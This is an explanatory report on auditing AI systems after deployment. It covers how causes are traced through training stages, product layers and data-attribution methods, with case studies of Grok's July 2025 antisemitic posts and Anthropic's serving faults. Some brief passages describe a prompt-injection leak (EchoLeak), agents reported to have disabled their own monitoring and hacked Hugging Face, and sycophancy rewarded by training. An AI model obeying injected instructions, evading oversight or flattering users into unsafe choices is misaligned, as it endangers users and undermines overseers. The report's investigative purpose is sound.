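# Auditing AI systems after deployment: why causes are hard to trace, and the case for oversight before release

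## What an investigator has to find out

A retrospective audit is an investigation, begun after an AI system is in use, into what caused the system's behaviour. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is built around a large language model, a program that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn text into more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that such models learn from examples instead of following written instructions, and that when a model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. An investigator will therefore usually find no written rule that explains the behaviour, and has to look for the cause in how the weights were trained and in what the company built around them.

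Developers test their systems before release, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes such testing as the dominant form of evaluation. Some faults still get past it and are first noticed when people complain, because data change after release, users adapt to what the system does, and people find uses that nobody planned for. Pre-release test results also predict real-world risk unreliably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

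### One complaint, and where it could come from

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's website offers an assistant that runs on a model rented from a large developer. A customer writes that she is having a tooth pulled on Thursday and will stop taking her blood thinner until then. The assistant calls this a sensible precaution. Her dentist later tells her it was not, and she complains. An investigator has to find out why the assistant agreed with her.

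The cause could lie as far back as data collection, when the developer gathers a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, and removes duplicates and harmful material. Perhaps the text includes thousands of forum posts that recommend stopping blood thinners before dental work, or perhaps a filter against dangerous medical content removed the pages that warned against stopping them. The model then learns to predict this text in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. If the forum posts are to blame, they influenced the model's weights then.

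Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. For this stage, contractors may have written sample conversations in which a helpful assistant always backs the customer's plan. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters liked answers that agreed with them, this training would have made the model more likely to agree with users in general, including about blood thinners.

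Or the cause may lie mostly outside the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The pharmacy's product might contain a hidden instruction to be brief and reassuring, or its search tool might have fetched an outdated leaflet.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole construction of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and then 50 or 100 billion from long documents. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning came last. For the larger model, everything up to the long documents took about 47 days of computing,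 and the rest took about nine. The short final stages could still be the cause of a habit, since their whole purpose is to change how the model answers. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage to prepare the model for later training. An investigator who blames fine-tuning for a habit therefore has to check whether earlier stages included similar examples.

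### Four questions

The pharmacy's investigator has to answer four questions.

1. Which component acted? It could be the model, the hidden instruction, the search tool or a filter that failed to step in.
2. What went into that component? For a model this means its training data, any earlier model it descends from, and the adjustments its developer made.
3. Which ingredient made the difference? Forum posts may be in the collection and still have nothing to do with the answer.
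4. Can anyone take that ingredient out, and does the behaviour go with it?

Even the question about components can be hard to answer. Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic, the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable 5 blocks a request that Mythos 5 fulfils, the reason lies outside the weights, and searching the training data would not reveal it. The investigator may also struggle to reproduce the assistant's behaviour. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes this difficulty to models that do not always give the same output, and to behaviour that depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model.

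Little public information exists about what went into a model. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, datasets from the platforms GitHub and HuggingFace, and "mathematical data and some image and caption datasets". Nobody could tell from this list which training data covered blood thinners. The pharmacy would struggle to learn more. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain an automated decision often does not have the evidence it needs.

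A complete list of everything that went into a system would not show which parts mattered. Nor would a full account of the training method, since *Auditing AI* notes that the same training procedure can produce vastly different models depending on the starting weights and the data. Some parts are also harder to remove than others. The pharmacy can delete a hidden instruction in a minute, but it can't delete forum posts from the model this way because they have no specific location in the weights.

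### What it means for an ingredient to be the cause

Here, an ingredient "made the difference" to a behaviour, or caused it, if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. This is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had gone differently.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, write it in the notation that statisticians use for medical trials. Let T be 1 if a training stage took place and 0 if it did not. Let Y(T) be some measure of the finished model's behaviour in each case. The effect of the stage is then

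τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is asked the same question 100 times and endorses the customer's plan 40 times, but would have endorsed it only 5 times without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the endorsement rate by 35 percentage points. Because an assistant's answers vary from one try to the next, a cause usually makes an answer more or less likely rather than certain or impossible.

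Only one of the two models exists, so the investigator can measure Y(1) on the deployed assistant but can't measure Y(0) directly. Getting Y(0) requires either training again without the suspected cause or estimating the result mathematically.

An investigator also has to define "without". Zhang and colleagues skip the weight adjustments of the suspected stage and carry out all the others. Someone investigating the forum posts might instead replace them with the same amount of unrelated text, or with sound medical advice. Each choice defines a different missing model, and the answers can differ.

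Causes are harder to trace when two of them were each sufficient. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal theories of blame have mostly dealt with small puzzles, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle. If either rock would have broken the bottle, taking away one throw changes nothing, so by the simple test neither thrower is to blame. The forum posts and the raters' preference for agreement could likewise each have been sufficient. To detect this, the investigator has to remove possible causes in combination, and ten possible causes have 1,024 combinations.

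A model's behaviour also depends partly on chance. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Each model was scored by how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Overall scores on one test differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44. If an investigator retrains a model without the suspected cause and a narrow behaviour shifts by ten points, the shift may be due to chance.

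### Changing anything changes everything

The investigator's task is harder because the ingredients do not make separate contributions. The classic explanation comes from a group of Google engineers, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper about the long-run cost of maintaining systems that teams build quickly. They used the term entanglement for cases where the effect of one input depends on all the others, so that nobody can change or judge one alone. (An earlier version, by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, already listed it.) They summarised the principle as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changing the values of one feature (an input variable), or adding or removing a feature, may change how the model uses all the others. They extended the principle to learning settings, sampling methods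 and data selection. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, give an example that looks harmless: switching a feature's default value from 0 to −1 can drastically change the behaviour of an entire system.

A regression with two features is enough to show the effect. Suppose rents in a town follow an exact rule based on floor area and number of rooms, with both features in standard deviations from the town's average. Bigger flats tend to have more rooms, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. The rule, in hundreds of euros above or below the average rent, is

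rent = 3 × area + 2 × rooms

An analyst who fits a regression to both features recovers the weights 3 and 2. If she drops the rooms feature and refits, the weight on area rises to 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, although the area data are unchanged. If she drops area instead, the weight on rooms rises to 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4.

| Features in the regression | Weight on area | Weight on rooms | Variation in rents explained |
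|---|---|---|---|
| Area and rooms | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Area only | 4.6 | – | 93.6% |
| Rooms only | – | 4.4 | 85.7% |

Leaving area out reduces the explained variation in rents by 14.3 percentage points, and leaving rooms out reduces it by 6.4. The other 79.3 points remain whichever feature is left out, because either one can account for them. As with the bottle and the two rocks, the data don't determine how to divide those points between area and rooms. Sculley and colleagues warn that in practice many learning methods credit two correlated features equally, or even pick the one that is not the cause.

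A language model has billions of weights instead of two, and it is trained in steps that build on one another. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates which small change to the current weights would reduce the error on that batch, and makes the change. If the batch with the forum posts were removed, every later step would start from slightly different weights and change them in a slightly different direction. Subtracting the forum posts' direct contribution from the finished model would not undo those later differences.

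Recent measurements fit the principle. Yahia and colleagues also examined 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing text from Reddit, the discussion site, brought the gender-bias score closer to neutral on two standard tests, but it raised the race-bias score on one test and lowered it on the other. So whether Reddit text makes a model more biased depends on the kind of bias and the test used. On one of the tests, models trained on either of two text collections alone preferred the stereotype in 60.97% and 61.92% of cases, while a model trained on a mixture of the two did so in 63.49%. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap of about one and a half points is not far outside the variation between seeds.

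Investigators can still answer some questions despite this entanglement. Yahia and colleagues followed a single model through its checkpoints, the copies of its weights that the developer had saved during training, and found that most of the bias appeared within roughly the first 7% of pretraining. Later stages changed it only slightly. The researchers could identify when the bias appeared with much more confidence than which text had caused it.

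### Why ordinary software is easier

In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a fault to the change that caused it. Programmers keep their code in a system that records every change with its date and author. If a program worked in March and fails in June, the engineer can test the version halfway between, see whether the fault is there, and halve the interval again. Ten such tests will usually find the faulty change among 1,000. The engineer can then read the faulty line, reverse the change and run the program to confirm the cause, all within an afternoon.

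Some software faults are harder to trace. Sculley and colleagues report that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. But compilers can at least list which parts of a program depend on which others, whereas comparable tools for tracing data dependencies were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. They add that a mature machine-learning system may consist of at most 5% learning code, with the rest ordinary software that moves data about. If the pharmacy's fault lies in that ordinary software, it should be easier to trace.

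### Audit and auditability

How far an investigator gets depends heavily on what the developer kept and is willing to show. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish audits from auditability, which people often confuse. An audit is a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence. Auditability is a property of the system and the organisation behind it, meaning that the data, decisions and processes an auditor needs are available and traceable.

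Auditors can examine a system that has very little auditability, but they will answer fewer questions. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with what defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The company disputed the charge of bias. Because it kept the formula secret, outsiders could describe the pattern but could not establish which factor or weighting produced it.

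Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats black-box access, the ability to send a system inputs and observe its outputs, as the minimum for an audit. White-box access adds the weights, the source code and the training procedure, and an auditor may need the training data as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors this kind of deep, secure access to the companies that train the most capable models. Olmo 3 is far more open than COMPAS. Its makers published every checkpoint and all the training data, so anyone with enough computing power can investigate it.

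Verma and colleagues argue that developers must build auditability into AI systems during development, and warn that an outside audit after release can delay remedies while harm spreads. The broader argument for early oversight is that requiring the most powerful developers to keep records, run tests and undergo outside review before release costs less than reconstructing causes afterwards.

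## Finding which part of a deployed product is responsible

Several layers of software stood between the pharmacy's customer and the model, and any of them could have changed the answer she got. It makes sense to investigate these layers first because testing them requires no retraining. For example, the pharmacy can delete the instruction to be reassuring, ask the same question 100 times, and compare the answers with the old ones. Unlike in most cases, the investigator can then measure both Y(1), the outcome with the instruction, and Y(0), the outcome without it.

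The comparison works only if she knows what the software sent to the model on the day of the complaint. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies store the inputs and outputs of every component, so that investigators can see what each one contributed. The table applies this advice to six layers.

| Layer | How it can change an answer | What the log has to contain |
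|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the hidden instruction) | Makes the model brief, reassuring or blunt | The full text as sent with each request |
| Memory | Adds details from the user's earlier chats | The notes recalled, with their dates |
| Retrieved documents | Supply an outdated leaflet or a misleading web page | A copy of the text at that moment |
| Tools | Return wrong data, or none | Every call, response and error, and the tool's version |
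| Filters | Block an answer, or fail to | Each filter's input, verdict and threshold |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | Sends a request to the wrong machine, or picks the wrong words | The model version, settings, server and software version |

An auditor needs more than a copy of the official system prompt, because other software may add text to it before it reaches the model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says this happened to its chatbot Grok.

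### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came without prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Outsiders quickly suspected a change to Grok's system prompt, which xAI publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 6 July, xAI had added an instruction that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. It removed the instruction on the evening of 8 July, according to GitHub's logs and The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably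 contributed too.

xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July, in a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code that prepares posts for Grok. The update accidentally attached eleven lines of old instructions to what the model received. Staff noticed the offensive posts the next morning and began to investigate, and they switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

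To find out which of the eleven lines were responsible, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour persists. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the behaviour to check that the problem was gone.

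This method is sound, and it suited this case. The triggering posts were on a public network, so xAI could repeat the failure, and eleven lines have only 2,048 possible combinations, far fewer than training examples have. But the line from GitHub was not among the eleven, so two changes that both encouraged Grok to offend had gone live within two days. xAI withdrew both and published no figures from its tests, such as how often Grok produced an offensive reply with and without each line, so an outsider can't tell how much each change contributed.

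Musk complicated the explanation on the day it came out. xAI had said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes. (A foundation model is the general-purpose model underneath a product.)

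Both could be right. Suppose Grok writes such posts only when it has both the old instructions and weights shaped by extremist web text. Removing either would stop the posts, so each is a counterfactual cause. The ablations xAI described varied the instructions, so they could show that the instructions mattered, but not that the model didn't. To show that, xAI would have had to give the same eleven lines to a model with different training.

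The historian Angus Johnston disputed the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content. He called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Grok's unprompted Nazi references support him to some extent. An instruction to match the tone of a thread explains why Grok echoed extremists, but not why it would bring up Hitler in a thread where nobody else had.

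### Three faults at once at Anthropic

The faults in Anthropic's Claude models were harder to notice than Grok's failure. In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, but at first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, says the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The investigators found three separate faults in the serving software.

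| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters and errors in the output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Wrong choice of next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it for follow-up questions. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their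 reports contradicted each other.

The second fault was easier to recognise. People who asked a question in English occasionally got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change responsible after eight days.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then picks one at random, leaving out the very unlikely ones. On one type of hardware, Anthropic splits this work among many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes left out. Engineers noticed the symptom in December 2024 and wrote the workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. This exposed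 a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip handles together), the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Faults in ordinary software are usually easier to trace than faults in a model's weights, but this one was still difficult. Finding a faulty change by repeatedly halving the range of suspect changes requires a test that fails reliably when the fault is present. Here the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, without knowing whether it had harmed that model.

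The first fix came four weeks after the first fault. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to noisy evaluations, which did not detect the problems users were reporting, and partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change.

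Logging which server handled each request can greatly reduce the number of requests an engineer needs to trace a fault. Suppose Claude normally fails 5% of some set of tasks, and 10% when a request goes to a wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. By the standard formula, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the engineer would need about 4.7 million requests from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misdirected, the rate rises to 5.8% and she would need about 12,500 from each period. With the log, she could compare the two groups of servers directly, 5% against 10%, and would need about 430 requests from each.

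She would still have to think of comparing servers. Reading the bad answers might give her the idea, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. The company acknowledges that these rules kept its engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

### What to keep when the system acts by itself

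More of the evidence is short-lived when the product is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Even the developer may not know why an agent acted as it did. In October 2026, OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for an agent's conduct, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

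Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of such incidents into three groups and identify the evidence each requires. System factors are choices the developer made, such as training data, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. For these, investigators need documentation and a log of what changed with each version. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden commands. For these, investigators need the user's request, everything the agent read and the state of each tool, for instance what was in a shopping cart before and after. Cognitive errors are visible lapses such as overlooking an input or misunderstanding the task. The best evidence for these is the agent's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, although this text does not always reflect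 how the model reached its decision.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email. Researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a user and get Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's software had failed to catch both the malicious input and the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or had recognised that they were not and complied anyway, and the two failures might need different repairs. To find out which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace. They would also need Microsoft's change logs to judge whether the repair was adequate.

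Companies often delete such records quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for approved customers. Under a 30-day rule, records from the first day of Anthropic's routing fault would have expired on 4 September, the day the company began to deploy the fix. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period because storage costs money and the logs contain private information. They propose that companies keep logs longer when an incident needs investigating, or from the start when an agent handles something risky, such as a user's finances. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could request the complete ones.

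### The duty to explain and the means to do it

xAI and Anthropic each investigated software that they ran themselves. The pharmacy is in a weaker position, since it rents its model and perhaps its search tool and its filters too. Piernot describes automated decisions in general as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and human interventions, often under the control of different organisations. If a lender rejects an application because of an AI-assisted credit score, European law increasingly makes clear which organisation has to answer for the decision. But the software supplier, the cloud company and the model's developer may each hold part of the explanation.

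The lender's own logs may not help much. According to Piernot, companies that connect an AI service to their systems often record its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the score thresholds for refusal. Suppliers also replace their models, so if an applicant complains in autumn about a decision made in spring, the model may no longer exist in that form. Without version records, the lender may be unable to tell which configuration rejected her.

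A lender can try to close this gap with contracts that require suppliers to keep version records and hand them over after a complaint. Such a contract would have been of limited use to an Anthropic customer in August 2025, because Anthropic did not yet know that requests were going to the wrong servers.

### Taking the company's word for it

In all these cases the public depended on the company's own account. With Grok, outsiders could check when the published prompt changed, but they could not check the code update that xAI blamed. Members of Congress from both parties also had to ask xAI for information. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025), they requested written answers about what tests xAI runs before an update and whether those tests had given any warning. They also noted that in May, after Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust,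 xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. Less than two months later, according to xAI, a code update changed the instructions Grok received.

Anthropic's account of the token-selection fault is easier to check because the company wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and gave the program to the engineers who had developed the faulty shortcut. Its figures for misdirected requests, however, come from internal logs.

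Ezell and colleagues note that developers have the most evidence about their own systems but poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that nobody outside validates their analyses. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) has since committed the company to publishing more, but the framework is voluntary and OpenAI wrote the terms. A month earlier, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of another OpenAI incident alongside the company's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

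## Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Suppose the pharmacy's investigator has removed the reassuring instruction and replaced the outdated leaflet, but the assistant still approves when customers stop taking their blood thinners. The behaviour then probably comes from the model's weights, and she wants to know which training texts produced it. Training data attribution means trying to estimate how much specific training examples contributed to a behaviour.

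A high attribution score for the forum posts is a prediction that a model trained without them would approve less often. The direct way to test this is counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again without the posts and asking it the same question. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, treat the effect of such a removal as the gold standard, and they ran the experiment on a small scale. They trained a model on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg, an archive of free books, and had it continue passages from them. For each of four outputs, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that an attribution method ranked as most influential and trained a new model on the rest. The new model gave the output a lower probability when their own method had chosen the passages than when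 any of three rival methods had.

Pretraining for Olmo 3 used about three million times as many tokens as this. Few investigators could afford to retrain a model of that size to test every suspicion, so attribution methods try to predict the result of retraining from the existing model.

### The influence function

Most of these methods go back to the influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017. Take a training document d and a query q, meaning a question together with the answer the model gave. Then

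influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

- L is the loss, the error that training reduces. For the query it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer, so a likelier answer has a lower loss. For a document it is the average of the same quantity over all the document's tokens.
- ∇L, the gradient, is a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
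- H, the Hessian, is a square table with a row and a column for each weight. Its entries give how much the slope for one weight changes when another weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

The formula follows from how the weights balance the documents' pulls, which cancel out when training has reached its lowest total loss. If document d then counts more by a small amount ε, the weights settle at a new point, shifted by −ε H⁻¹∇L(d). Multiplying that shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the query's loss, which is −ε times the influence. A positive influence therefore means more of d would make the answer more likely. Removing one of N documents corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the query's loss should rise by the influence divided by N.

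In a model with a single weight, if the gradient is −2 for the query and −3 for the document d, and H is 4, the influence is (−2 × −3) / 4 = 1.5. In a collection of 1,000 documents, removing d would raise the query's loss by 0.0015, which would lower the probability of the answer from, say, 40% to 39.94%. If H were 40, the influence would be 0.15, because the other documents would constrain the weight ten times as strongly.

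The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum loss and that the change to the data is small. Developers usually stop training a large language model before that point, and removing thousands of forum posts is not a small change. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add that an estimate of the effect of giving a document slightly less weight does not justify a conclusion about removing or replacing it.

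### Making it affordable

The main obstacle is that the matrix H is so large. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models by adjusting only 129.9 million added weights, a small fraction of the total. Even for those weights, H would have about 17 quadrillion entries. Three well-known methods avoid writing out the full matrix.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the model separately. It replaces the layer's table with two much smaller ones, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals at its output, then corrects the scale of the result. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the two smaller tables have 32 million entries in total, compared with 256 trillion in the original. EK-FAC ignores how weights in different layers affect one another, and it assumes that a layer's inputs and error signals vary independently.

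TRAK shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list, then estimates the curvature from these lists. One version that Yu and colleagues tested used lists of 4,000 numbers. Random compression roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, but halving the error requires a list four times as long, so TRAK can easily rank two documents with nearly equal influence in the wrong order.

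TracIn leaves out H and uses the checkpoints that the developer saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the query's gradient by the document's gradient and by the size of the training step, then adds up the results. A training step on the document moves the weights against the document's gradient, so the product estimates how much that step helped with the query. The sum doesn't account for how later steps strengthened or erased the effect of an earlier one. TracIn also can't be used if the developer deleted the checkpoints.

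### Fifty documents that state the same fact

Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence can mislead an investigator when many documents contain the same information. Suppose a model learns an invented fact from 50 documents. Its probability of answering correctly starts at 0, and each document closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, so after n documents the probability is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Documents that state the fact | Probability of the correct answer |
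|---|---|
| 50 | 99.999% |
| 49 | 99.998% |
| 25 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the 50 documents lowers the probability by about 0.0004 percentage points, and the 50 individual effects add up to less than 0.02 points. Yet together the documents are the whole cause, since the model would never give the answer without them.

This is the example of the two rocks and the bottle, but with 50 rocks. An investigator could correctly report that no single forum post had any noticeable influence, even if the forum as a whole did. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that the summed scores of documents do not equal the effect of the group. To estimate the group's effect, she would have to suspect the forum already and estimate what happens when all its posts are removed together. She would also have to find the copies, quotations and paraphrases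 elsewhere in the collection, because the table suggests that even five leftover documents could preserve most of the behaviour.

### A test with known answers

Attribution methods are hard to judge on a real model because nobody knows the right answer. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues at Northeastern University and MIT avoided this problem with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which uses made-up facts that a model can only have learned from the documents that state them.

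In one of Yu and colleagues' two tasks, each fact concerns an invented function that always returns the same invented value. Another language model wrote short documents about each function, in styles ranging from a beginner's tutorial to a cheat sheet. The second task uses invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending luggage to one queue or another depending on whether it is torn. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on these documents and then asked about the facts in wording the documents never used. Each attribution method ranked all the training documents by their influence on the answer. If N documents stated the fact, the method's recall was the share of them in its top N.

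TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with 50 functions and one document for each to below 0.1 with 50 documents for each function. EK-FAC's recall fell less, from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Adding facts made much less difference than adding documents per fact.

Distractors, which were single lines in exactly the question's format that ended in the same value but were about a different function, reduced recall even more. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero however many documents there were, and EK-FAC's fell too. The recall score is based on the assumption that the distractors contributed nothing to the answer, which is not certain. Training on the question's wording followed by the same value may well have made the model somewhat more likely to produce that value. TRAK's low recall therefore shows that it failed to find the documents that taught the fact,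 but not how badly it would have predicted the effect of retraining.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score documents. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the standard score averages them with all the others. The usual loss makes this worse because it scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact well enough to predict the key token with 99% probability, that token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its unscaled size, while filler words that are hard to guess keep most of theirs.

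The correction is to calculate the documents' gradients from a different loss, −log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor 1 − p, and to average only the highest-scoring tokens in a document, for example the top ten. In one test with distractors, the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients, had a recall of 0.01. Changing the loss raised it to 0.35, keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The six don't include standard TRAK because it doesn't score tokens separately.

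Finding the right documents is only a proxy for predicting how the model would behave without them, so Yu and colleagues also retrained the model. Using an older benchmark of factual questions, they removed the documents each method ranked highest, trained again, and measured how far accuracy dropped. A bigger drop means the method picked documents that mattered more. When the most documents were removed, the new loss increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. These results are better evidence for the new loss than the recall figures are. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test.

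The pharmacy's investigator could not simply apply the corrected methods. Yu and colleagues tested single-token answers, but the assistant wrote its customer a paragraph. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between their two tasks, and in a real investigation there is no known answer to check that choice against.

An experiment that Matlin and colleagues recount suggests that examining individual tokens can help trace a habit as well as a fact. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find what made a small model produce toxic text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words or from odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers separated these and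 penalised only the toxic passages, about 2% of all tokens, during pretraining, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

### Which outputs taught the model its habit?

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause in the pharmacy's case because it can spread a rewarded habit well beyond the answers that raters scored. Its training examples are rollouts, the model's own scored outputs. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can find the rollouts responsible for a behaviour. Nautiyal, an independent researcher, released the test as BehaviorTrace in October 2026.

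The planted behaviour was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the rollouts, chosen at random, could earn a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that earned the bonus are the known cause of the behaviour. Retraining in a closely matched earlier setup supports this. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts did not change it.

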